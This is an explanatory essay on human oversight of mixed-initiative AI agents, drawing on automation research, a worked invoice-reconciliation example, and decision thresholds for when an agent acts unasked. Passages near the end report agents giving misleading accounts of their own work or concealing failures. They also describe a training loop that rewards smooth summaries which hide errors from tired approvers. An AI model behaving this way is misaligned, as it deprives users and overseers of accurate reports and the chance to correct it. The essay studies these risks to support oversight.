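# Mixed-initiative AI agents and human oversight of shared tasks

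## Agents that work beside their users, and what overseeing them requires

A mixed-initiative agent is a computer program that shares a task with a person, where either of them may start an action or change direction without being asked by the other. Most such agents now run on large language models, but the idea is older. In the 1990s Eric Horvitz at Microsoft built LookOut, a calendar program that parsed a user's email, estimated whether the user wanted to schedule something, and in one of its modes went ahead by itself. Today's agents can do more, such as editing documents, filling in web forms and preparing payments, often while the user is busy with the same work. The user is usually the only person in a position to catch their mistakes.

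An accountant at a small firm might have a spreadsheet of forty supplier invoices to reconcile. She has to check each invoice against the order and the goods that arrived, then pay it. An agent has access to the same spreadsheet, the firm's mailbox and its banking software. While she works on row 12, the agent, without being asked, fills in missing invoice numbers further down, changes entries that look like typing errors, and prepares payments for rows that seem complete. In row 31 it finds an invoice for £4,180 against an order for £4,810, assumes two digits were swapped, and changes the invoice amount to £4,810. But the supplier had billed less because part of the delivery was missing, so the firm will overpay by £630 if the payment goes out.

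An assistant that only answers questions could not have changed row 31 itself. It might have given the accountant the same bad advice, but she would have had to type the new figure herself, which would have given her another chance to think. An agent that works alone and reports at the end could easily have made the same mistake and others, but when it hands the sheet back, the accountant knows that the agent did the work and that it is time to check it. In a shared sheet, the agent's changes are mixed with her own while she works, and there is no clear point at which to check them unless the designer builds one in.

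*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of who initiates an AI's help, separately from the help itself. Its 66 participants solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides blocking cars aside to free a red one. Each puzzle came with a budget of $3, which shrank by a cent a second and by five cents for every move the AI made. In one condition, participants pressed a button when they wanted help. In the other, they set an idle time before the puzzle began, and the AI took over the board whenever they had done nothing for that long. Both conditions used the same solver, so only the initiative differed. Participants did about equally well either way, but those with the timer thought better of the AI, even when they finished with little money left. The solver always found the shortest solution, so participants had no errors to catch and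 the experiment provides no evidence about oversight. It does give a reason to be cautious about user satisfaction as a measure, since people's opinion of an agent can rise when the work has not improved.

### Four abilities

Oversight means monitoring what an agent does, judging whether it is right, and being able to stop, correct or reverse it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly define it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. They note that the European Union's AI Act makes such oversight a legal duty, including the ability to disregard or reverse a system's output. A user can easily have some of these abilities without the others, so it helps to consider separately the abilities to notice, judge, intervene and reverse. The accountant could lose each of them over row 31.

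In the first case, the agent changes the figure without marking the cell. The accountant is working nineteen rows up. She took in the delivery herself and would know at a glance that £4,810 is too much. The pause button and undo both work, but none of this helps because nothing draws her eye to row 31. The case is plausible, since Mitchell and colleagues list silent edits and deletions of files among the known risks of agents, along with unauthorised financial transactions.

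In a variation of this case, the agent colours the cell yellow, but a colleague took in the delivery. The accountant sees the change at once, compares it with the order, finds that the two figures agree, and moves on. The note about the missing goods is in an email she has never opened. She cannot judge the change without that information, so a brighter yellow would not help.

Knowing that the agent is wrong doesn't help much either if she can't correct it in time. She might change the figure back to £4,180, only for the agent to change it again because it still treats that figure as a typing error. Or she might not find the pause control, which is in another window, until after the payment has gone out.

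The remaining issue is reversal. Undo restores the cell, but it does not recover the £630 from the supplier's bank. Users can easily overlook this difference in a product full of confirmation buttons. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, states in its agent's documentation that an approval governs the proposed action and "does not reverse work already completed."

Some of these losses matter more than others. As long as the accountant can reverse everything, an error she finds on Friday does little more harm than one she finds straight away. She can also pause the agent on suspicion alone, before she has judged anything. But nothing seems to substitute for noticing, because the other three abilities cannot be used until somebody sees that something happened.

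Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking an agent's work only after it finishes is not enough. Reviewing outputs misses many of the errors that AI systems make, and testing before release cannot cover every sequence of steps open to a program designed to work without step-by-step instructions. Someone therefore has to assess the agent's actions while it runs, and that person is the user. A control-room operator's main duty may be monitoring, but the accountant also has her own rows to reconcile, and watching the agent leaves her less time for them.

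### Levels and stages of automation

How much the agent does by itself also matters. In a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels of automation. A level of automation is the share of a task, from gathering information to carrying out the action, that the machine does itself. The table uses the later, standard form of the scale and applies each level to row 31.

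| Level | What the machine does | Row 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | The accountant handles the mismatch alone |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | The agent lists every way to treat the mismatch |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It offers two: correct the figure or query the supplier |
| 4 | Recommends one | It suggests £4,810 in a comment |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It changes the cell after a click |
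| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It changes the cell after thirty seconds without an objection |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It changes the cell and colours it yellow |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It changes the cell; only the version history shows the edit |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it sees reason to | It reports only the edits that it rates as important |
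| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It changes the cell and gives her neither notice nor a say |

A single number is too coarse for most real systems, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of a job and hardly any of another. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The ten-step scale fits the choice of an action best, while a rougher range from low to high is enough for gathering and analysing information. They also proposed that designers set the level at each stage by first considering its effect on the person's performance, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its wrong actions would be.

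The invoice agent's score varies widely from stage to stage. It does nearly all the gathering, opening the invoices, orders and emails by itself, and nearly all the analysis, matching documents and spotting figures that disagree. It chooses what to do about a mismatch at level 7 if it colours the cells it changes, and at level 8 if it doesn't. If it carries out payments at level 5, it prepares them and then shows the accountant an approval prompt, a request for the user to allow an action before the agent takes it.

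The accountant has firm control over the last stage, because no money moves until she clicks to approve it. But the amount in the prompt, "Pay £4,810", comes from a choice the agent made two stages earlier, at level 7 or 8, when it misread a short delivery as a typing mistake. If the prompt shows only the supplier and the amount, she can approve it with full attention and still overpay.

The scale also does not cover initiative. It ranks how much of a decision the machine takes over, regardless of who raised the matter. An agent at level 4 may make one suggestion because the accountant asked for it, or sixty in an hour on its own initiative. Sixty suggestions demand more of her attention, but the agent is still at level 4. A description of a mixed-initiative agent therefore has to include both its level at each stage and what it may start unasked.

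### Products in use in late 2026

Agents with initiative reached a wide public in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent runs on its own cloud computer, keeps working after the user closes the app, and makes suggestions unprompted. It checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and it shows a complete trail of what it has done and plans to do. A second agent on the same machine must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

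OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that each dot likewise has a cloud computer and browser, connects to more than 4,000 apps, and can suggest next steps or complete them. While the user is doing something else, the dot uses read-only tools to look through the connected apps for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats a story from OpenAI's launch that resembles the accountant's case: an early tester's dot found that he had never invoiced a publication, drew up the invoice, and sent it once he approved. On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises, among other uses, a dot that sees a price drop on a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy,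 and starts a refund request after the user agrees.

Muse and Dots share the user's accounts and errands more than the user's screen. Desktop agents come closer to sharing the screen. In April 2026 OpenAI gave Codex, its agent for software developers, the ability to see, click and type in any application on the user's computer with its own cursor. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) says that several agents can work on one Mac in parallel while the user works in other apps, and that Codex also proposes work unasked, for instance by finding comments in a document that need the user's attention. Even here, the selling point is that the agent and user don't interfere with each other. They would work more closely if they wrote in the same cells, and how to arrange their cursors is a design problem in itself.

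Rival products are arriving quickly. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) names the startup Instinct and Anthropic's Duet among them. Siegler argues that initiative will make these products succeed where earlier assistants failed, because most people don't know what to ask of a program that can do anything. That seems right about consumers, and it suggests that agents will get more initiative. Siegler adds that many early adopters already let their agents complete certain tasks in the background.

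Users of Dots choose what the dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a new activity view that lets them monitor, stop or redirect its background work. These features mostly help with noticing and intervening. They help less with judging, since a list of actions does not contain the email about the missing goods. Reversal has the least support. The closest feature in Meta's announcement is a purchase-protection scheme from the payment service Link, with free returns on eligible goods. Timing can also make a control less effective. An approval prompt from xAI's agent stays open if it appears in a chat the user is taking part in, but expires after about ten minutes if the work started without the user, so an accountant who is at lunch may miss it.

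These descriptions show that the controls exist, but not whether people catch errors with them. Mitchell and colleagues are pessimistic that they do. They argue that the longer people oversee and rely on automation, the more they lose the skills and the grasp of the situation that they would need to correct it. This loss is one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who must take over a task from a machine perform it more slowly and less well. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's studies of automation, chatbots and coding agents and reports no new experiment.

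A reasonable counterargument is that sharing a task might keep the user better informed than delegating it would, even if it leaves her less informed than doing everything herself. The accountant who works in the spreadsheet all afternoon knows the suppliers, remembers the orders, and may notice a wrong figure minutes after it appears. If she had handed over the whole job and come back at five o'clock, she would have had to check work she hadn't followed.

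The answer therefore depends on measuring what share of the agent's errors the accountant catches before the money leaves, and comparing it with the share she would catch if the agent only answered questions or only reported at the end. It also depends on which design features change that share. Whether she has meaningful human control, in the sense that the system responds to human reasons and some person can understand and answer for what it does, depends largely on the same measurement.

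## How people stop noticing errors when a machine shares the work

In her first week with the agent, the accountant compares every change it makes with the order and the delivery note, and nearly all of them are right. In the second week she reads the coloured cells and skips the paperwork. By the end of the month she mostly just notices that some cells are coloured. The agent is as accurate as it was on the first day, but she would now miss the error in row 31.

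Many researchers think a decline like this reinforces itself. Help that is usually right leads people to check less. People who check less know less about the state of the task, so when something goes wrong they react late or do the wrong thing. They also lose the practice that let them recognise errors, because the machine now does the work. These are separate claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. Most of the evidence comes from process plants, cockpits and cars rather than from AI agents.

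### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made most of this case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, along with the duty to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. The irony is that only someone who is already running the process can monitor it and take over well.

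An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controls may take over with a beginner's skill, when something is probably already wrong with the plant. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

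She also described how manual operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up predictions and partly made decisions more than a set of readings. Someone who has to step in within seconds has no time to do this, and acts on very little information.

Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Managers may make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot offset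 the effects of a failing engine. The pilot learned of the problem only when the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it has followed its rules. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This applies almost exactly to AI agents. In this case, £4,810 looks acceptable because it matches the order.

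Bainbridge argues for these claims but reports no experiment of her own, and one of her examples counts against them. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Those operators were unlikely to lose their manual skills. She also noted that frequent alarms keep people in practice, so skills should decline most with machines that rarely require intervention.

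### Steady reliability and complacency

Complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after a run of successes. For years NASA used the word as a category for coding aircraft incidents, although nobody had defined it well. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they describe as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance.

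Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched the gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the software missed. For some people the software's success rate stayed the same, and for others it alternated every ten minutes between low and high. After about twenty minutes, people whose software had a constant success rate were catching substantially fewer of its misses than the others were.

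An earlier report by the same researchers, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives more detail on a test of this design with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The steady software caught 14 of them for half of its users and 9 for the other half, while the variable software switched between those two rates. The experimenters told everyone that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but also told them to concentrate on the other two tasks. The steady and variable groups did not differ reliably in the first block but did in all eleven later ones. The variable group was soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed, while the steady group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last twenty minutes, the steady group improved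 but still did not catch up.

People whose steady software caught 9 malfunctions and missed 7 in ten minutes watched it no better than people whose software caught 14 and missed 2. Each of these subgroups had only six members, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. But on its face the result doesn't fit the usual explanation, that people relax because the machine performs well. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest instead that people form a view of a machine early, and that consistent behaviour then reinforces it. If so, an agent that performs consistently may make its user less watchful even if it isn't excellent.

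Another result from the 1993 experiments matters more for shared work. Participants caught the misses very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the software was steady. Their attention lapsed when they had other things to do, and users of mixed-initiative agents nearly always do.

Checking less is not always a mistake, though. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

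where p is the chance that a change is wrong, d is the chance that a check will reveal the error, L is the loss that this would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that checking one change costs the accountant £1 of her time and reveals nine errors in ten, and that a typical error costs £630. If one change in 200 is wrong, a check saves £2.84 on average, and skipping it is complacent. If one in 1,000 is wrong, a check saves 57p, and she is right to skip it. The trouble is that she learns p mostly by checking. If an update makes the agent worse, or a new supplier's invoices confuse it, someone who has quite sensibly stopped looking will be slow to find out.

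The harm an error could do matters as much as the error rate, so even a very low rate does not justify skipping a check when an airliner could be lost. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit took off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. As Kaber and Endsley recount, they had relied on an automatic warning, which did not work that day, and had not checked the settings by hand. Only one person on board survived.

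### Awareness and late intervention

Skipped checks would do limited harm if people still knew what was going on. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. It means perceiving what is happening in a task, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. In row 31, it would mean seeing the new figure, knowing that the delivery was short, and foreseeing the overpayment. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation without warning and asking people what was happening.

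Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. They compared five levels of control, from choosing unaided to leaving everything to the program, and then the program failed. Low awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. People with more automation had generally still taken in the facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people watching a program produce an answer instead of working one out themselves.

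In a later experiment, Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, with a reward for each box cleared and a penalty for each one missed. The task involved four jobs: monitoring the screen, thinking of options, selecting one and carrying it out. Each of ten levels of automation divided these jobs differently between student and computer. In two of the four trials, the computer handed the student full control three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze while the student answered questions. While everything worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer only helped carry out their choices.

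In 1999, Endsley and Kaber published *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which seems to be a fuller account of this experiment. They found that the advantage disappeared when the automation failed. People recovered worse after a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves, as the out-of-the-loop argument predicts. But awareness was higher when the computer did the selecting, perhaps because the students had more attention left for the screen. Poor awareness therefore cannot fully explain why people take over badly.

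In the same experiment, performance was significantly worse when the person and the machine generated options together than when either did so alone. A user is in much the same position when an agent keeps proposing alternatives while she is thinking of her own.

Results like these vary from one experiment to the next, so Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. As machines took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware and coped worse with failures. These two problems grew sharply when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. This is probably because people given an analysis must still look at the facts to make a decision, but they can accept a machine's decision without looking. In the accountant's case, the agent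 crosses this boundary when it resolves the mismatch in row 31 instead of only pointing it out.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubt that this trade-off carries over to real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they did not find it among professional operators in realistic simulations of a nuclear control room. This is a serious objection, because participants in laboratory experiments often learn a simplified task on the day of the study. Professional operators know their plant, work in crews, and have procedures for when the automation fails, any of which might protect them.

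Expertise does not always protect people's awareness, however. *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) tested 16 certified air traffic controllers on working equipment with simulated traffic. The controllers used paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts between aircraft, or a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. Overall, more automation lowered their awareness and raised their workload, although on some measures awareness was lowest with the electronic strips. The controller who assisted at each station also looked less at the radar and more at the new tool. Yet where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated the controllers' work as better with more automation, so lower awareness need not harm the work as long as the tool is right.

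The accountant is hard to match to any one of these groups. She is an expert, like the nuclear operators, but she works alone, no alarm sounds for a misread invoice, and nobody has trained her to handle the agent's failures. Until someone measures how people in her position perform, it seems safer to assume the trade-off applies to her.

### Why staying active may not be enough

Mixed-initiative agents appear to solve this problem, since the user never stops working. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether that keeps people alert. They analysed data from 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other was told that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects in red. The robot only simulated the inspection. The marks were perfect for the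 first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five of the 24 defects had no mark.

Each image was blurred except inside a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record where each participant looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, took about the same time, and said afterwards that they had felt responsible and made a real effort. But the people working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five critical defects, while those working with the robot found 3.3.

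Cymek and colleagues were looking for social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into a solitary one. Strangely, people showed no visible drop in effort. The researchers' explanation is that people kept looking at the boards but processed less of what they saw. The evidence is rather thin, because it rests on five defects per person and the reported p-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about .07.

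The loss is also small compared with what the robot contributed. People working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and missed about 19. People working with the robot missed about 1.7 each, assuming they left its correct marks in place. If they had searched as attentively as the people working alone, they would have missed about 0.8, so inattention roughly doubled the number of missed defects. A company that tracked only how long its staff spent reviewing and how much of each page they looked at would not have detected this.

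Drivers can also look straight at a problem without acting on it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise highly reliable automated driving on a test track. After half an hour, the car in front swung out of the lane to reveal either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues attribute this to mistaken expectations, because the drivers had not understood that they needed to act.

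Reminders to pay attention can do little about such an expectation. The accountant may look straight at a yellow cell and still assume that the agent has read the email about the missing goods.

This weakens the hope that sharing a task will keep the user informed, but does not rule it out. Cymek's participants inspected the boards that contained the errors and still missed more of them, whereas the accountant may be working far from row 31. But some kinds of work, such as taking in the deliveries, should help. She could also work out every row herself and compare her answers with the agent's, but then the agent would save her no work. Bainbridge mentions a similar case, a 1980 study in which operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Overall performance was worse than without the computer.

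### Loss of skill

Skill loss is the most serious part of the argument because a lost skill takes time to rebuild, whereas a lapse of attention can end as soon as somebody points it out. It is also the part with the least direct evidence here, because laboratory participants usually stay for an hour or two, which is too short for a skill to decay.

Short periods of automation seem harmless. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one of the tasks to software for ten minutes, and then gave it back. They repeated this four times and found no lasting loss in manual performance. They cautioned that longer periods of automation might have different effects, and Bainbridge's operators had spent years away from the controls.

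Mitchell and colleagues believe this kind of decay has already begun with AI. They cite studies of sustained AI use that report weaker critical thinking and less vigilance for abnormal cases, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. But reduced connectivity does not mean that a skill has been lost. A person using a calculator presumably does less mental arithmetic too, but could still do some without it. Their point about beginners is stronger. Someone who learns a job with an agent from the start may never acquire the knowledge needed to check its work. Experts face a milder version of this risk when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

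The accountant's skill is mostly knowledge of this kind. She has read suppliers' invoices for years, so she knows that one often ships short and another bills in advance. If the agent reads the invoices from now on, her knowledge will slowly go out of date, and a newly hired colleague will never learn it. That seems plausible enough to plan for, but showing it would require comparing people who use an agent with people who don't over a period of months, then having both groups do the task unaided.

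### What is known about AI agents

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) ran what they call the first controlled study of how developers work with coding agents. The 20 participants were students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used an agent. Each spent 40 minutes on programming problems with Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and another 40 with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs code by itself. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. On the tasks they got right, the time they had to put in fell from 25.1 minutes with Copilot to 12.5 with the agent.

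When asked to compare the two tools, however, 55% of the participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. With so few people, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but participants' comments were consistent with it. One said that the agent's output seemed hidden, and another said that Copilot's bad code and errors had helped them understand the changes.

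To check the work, participants always ran the code themselves with Copilot, but with OpenHands they tended to ask the agent to run it and then explain what it had changed. One participant asked whether the agent had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. This was the right question, but the participant was relying on the agent to answer it.

With more automation, users did less independent checking and perhaps understood less. But the work got better, and Chen and colleagues did not plant errors to see whether users would catch them. Their agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that is far behind current ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, but if Bainbridge is right, users will also have less reason to check and less practice at finding the mistakes that remain.

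Users may not notice any of this happening. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) includes a preliminary study in which 12 people could describe lapses in their oversight of AI but might not recognise one at the time. If that holds more widely, asking the accountant whether she still feels in control will not reliably show whether she is. The controlled experiment that followed, with 36 programmers, bears more directly on whether people catch an agent's errors.

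Mitchell and colleagues cite other people's work showing that experienced developers who oversee coding agents trust an agent's plan to match what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also cite evidence that users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. These habits save time and are usually harmless, which is presumably why people form them.

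Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is already under way. This difference suggests that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

These studies provide modest direct evidence that people check an agent's work less independently, and weaker evidence that they understand it less well. The claims that they therefore intervene too late, and that they lose skill with long use, still rest mainly on evidence from aircraft, industrial plants and cars.

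An agent's errors can be harder to notice than those machines' errors, but its user may have more time to find them. In the flight simulation, a malfunction moved a needle away from the centre of its gauge, where anyone who looked could see it. An agent's error may be a plausible figure in a tidy spreadsheet. Mitchell and colleagues also point to research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own work or concealed failures, so even a user who checks may not learn the truth. But the accountant may have until Friday's payment run to check, whereas Victor's drivers had only seconds.

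AI agents may also introduce a problem that autopilots did not have, because autopilots did not learn from the pilot's inattention. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that begins when tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, whereas alert users examine plans and sometimes refuse them. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains the next version on them, the training rewards confident summaries, fewer interruptions, and simplified plans that are easy to skim, because these win approval. They also make the next user less attentive, so the approvals become even less informative.

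When an agent is trained on user approval, the training signal could weaken quickly as users miss more errors. Suppose users approve every correct action and a fraction m of the wrong ones. Being right rather than wrong then raises the agent's average approval by 1 − m. That gain is 0.9 if attentive users approve one wrong action in ten, but only 0.2 if tired users approve eight in ten. In the second case, the agent can get most of the available approval without doing the work correctly. A summary that makes errors harder to spot raises m further, so training would favour it even if nobody intended that.

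Mitchell and colleagues do not show that any company's agent has gone through this loop. It depends on developers treating users' approvals as evidence of good work without checking them against an independent measure, a check they recommend. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which they see as another reason not to count on human correction. But relying less on users' approvals in training also reduces the damage a careless approval can do to the next version of the agent.

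## Deciding when the agent may act without being asked

When the agent reached row 31, it could have changed the invoice from £4,180 to £4,810, asked the accountant whether to change it, or left the row alone. A correct change would have saved her a minute's work, while a wrong one would have cost the firm £630 if nobody caught it. Asking would have taken a little of her attention whether or not the change was correct. The correct amount is uncertain when the agent has to choose, so its designer needs a rule for picking one of the three options.

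In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out a rule for when LookOut, a calendar program that read a user's email, should act without being asked. At the time, some interface researchers wanted programs that acted for the user, and others wanted better tools for users to operate themselves. Horvitz thought good software could do both, and he set out twelve principles for designing it.

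Five of the principles concern the decision to step in. The agent should add real value over doing the job by hand, allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, consider where the user's attention is, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, and ask when the answer would settle an important doubt. Another four limit the damage from bad guesses. Users should be able to start or stop the agent easily, dismiss unwanted help with little effort, and refine the agent's output. An agent that is unsure should do less but do it correctly. The last three call for the agent to behave politely, remember recent exchanges, and keep learning from the user's behaviour.

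None of the twelve principles directly covers whether the user will notice a mistake. LookOut hardly needed one that did, because it opened a calendar in front of the user as they read their email, where they could see what it had done.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was low, it did nothing; if it was medium, it asked the user; and if it was high, it filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If it couldn't work out the day, it opened the most likely week instead of guessing the day.

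The cut-off points come from expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability that the user has a certain goal, given what the agent can observe. The expected utility of any option is then

p × (its value if the goal is present) + (1 − p) × (its value if the goal is absent)

For row 31, the goal is present if the accountant, knowing all the facts, would want the invoice changed to £4,810. The values below are invented, and 1 is the best outcome.

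| Option | Goal present | Goal absent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5p |

Asking becomes better than doing nothing when 0.7 + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.5p, which gives p ≈ 0.33. Acting becomes better than asking when p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p ≈ 0.78. So the agent should do nothing when p is below 0.33, ask when p is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act when p is above 0.78.

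The same result follows from a general rule. A bolder option beats a more cautious one when

p > b / (b + g)

where b is how much worse the bolder option is if the goal is absent, and g is how much better it is if the goal is present. Compared with asking, acting loses 0.7 if the accountant doesn't want the change and gains only 0.2 if she does, so the threshold is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. An agent that could not ask would have to choose between acting and doing nothing, and would act above 0.6.

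Suppose the agent estimates p at 0.85 for row 31, because two swapped digits usually mean a typing error. That is above 0.78, so the agent changes the cell. The decision is reasonable given those numbers, although it turns out badly.

The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and less of a problem when a large screen has room for an extra window. LookOut's users could set the utilities or just choose the two thresholds. They could also run it in a manual mode, where it displayed only a red tick when it would otherwise have acted, and a summary of what it would have done. This seems a good way to introduce any agent with initiative, because the user can judge its guesses before they have any effect.

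A larger difficulty is estimating p. An email's text is a fairly good guide to whether its reader wants to schedule something, but row 31 depends on a delivery the agent knows nothing about. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* that an agent's confidence covers only the possibilities its model of the task includes. If the agent has no category for short deliveries, its 0.85 may be accurate for mismatches in general but much too high for a supplier that often ships short. Raising the threshold a little does not fix this, but asking the accountant might, because they may know about the delivery.

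### When the user may miss the mistake

Horvitz gives an unwanted action a single value, but in a shared spreadsheet that value depends heavily on whether anybody notices the action. The extension below is not part of Horvitz's model, and its numbers are also invented.

Let a wrong change be worth 0.5 if the accountant notices it and puts it right, and −2 if she misses it. If she notices a fraction n of wrong changes, a wrong change is worth on average

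0.5n − 2(1 − n) = 2.5n − 2

At n = 0.8 this equals 0, the value in the table above. The threshold of 0.78 is therefore correct only if she catches four wrong changes in five. If she catches only two in five, a wrong change is worth −1 and the expected utility of acting falls to 2p − 1, so acting is better than asking only when p is above 0.89.

| Share of wrong changes she notices | Average value of a wrong change | Act when p is above |
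|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.78 |
| 60% | −0.5 | 0.86 |
| 40% | −1 | 0.89 |
| 20% | −1.5 | 0.92 |

At p = 0.85, the agent should change row 31 itself if the user notices 80% of its errors, but ask her if she notices 40%. An agent should take less initiative as its user notices fewer of its errors, even if it is no less accurate. A product that grants more autonomy after a long run of approvals may do the opposite, because people also approve more when they have stopped checking.

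People may often stop checking because the agent is good, in which case it arguably deserves more freedom. Under the model, an agent that is right 97% of the time in cases like row 31 clears every threshold in the table. But that accuracy has to be measured by an independent check, because an inattentive user's lack of complaints is weak evidence.

For the same user, n also varies with how often the agent acts. The accountant has time to check every change if the agent makes five an hour, but not if it makes two hundred. If a designer measures n during a cautious trial and then lowers the threshold, the figure will be wrong, so the designer has to measure n at the threshold the agent will have in real use. Testers can do this by planting errors and counting how many the user catches.

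An agent that does more when the user seems rushed could easily be making the wrong adjustment, because hurry can either lower or raise the threshold for acting. Horvitz observes that inaction does more harm when the user is rushed, which is a reason to act sooner. Questions are presumably more annoying too. If hurry reduces the value of asking by 0.1, whether or not the goal is present, the threshold drops from 0.78 to 0.67. But a rushed accountant also checks less. If the share of errors she notices falls to 40% at the same time, the threshold rises to 0.84.

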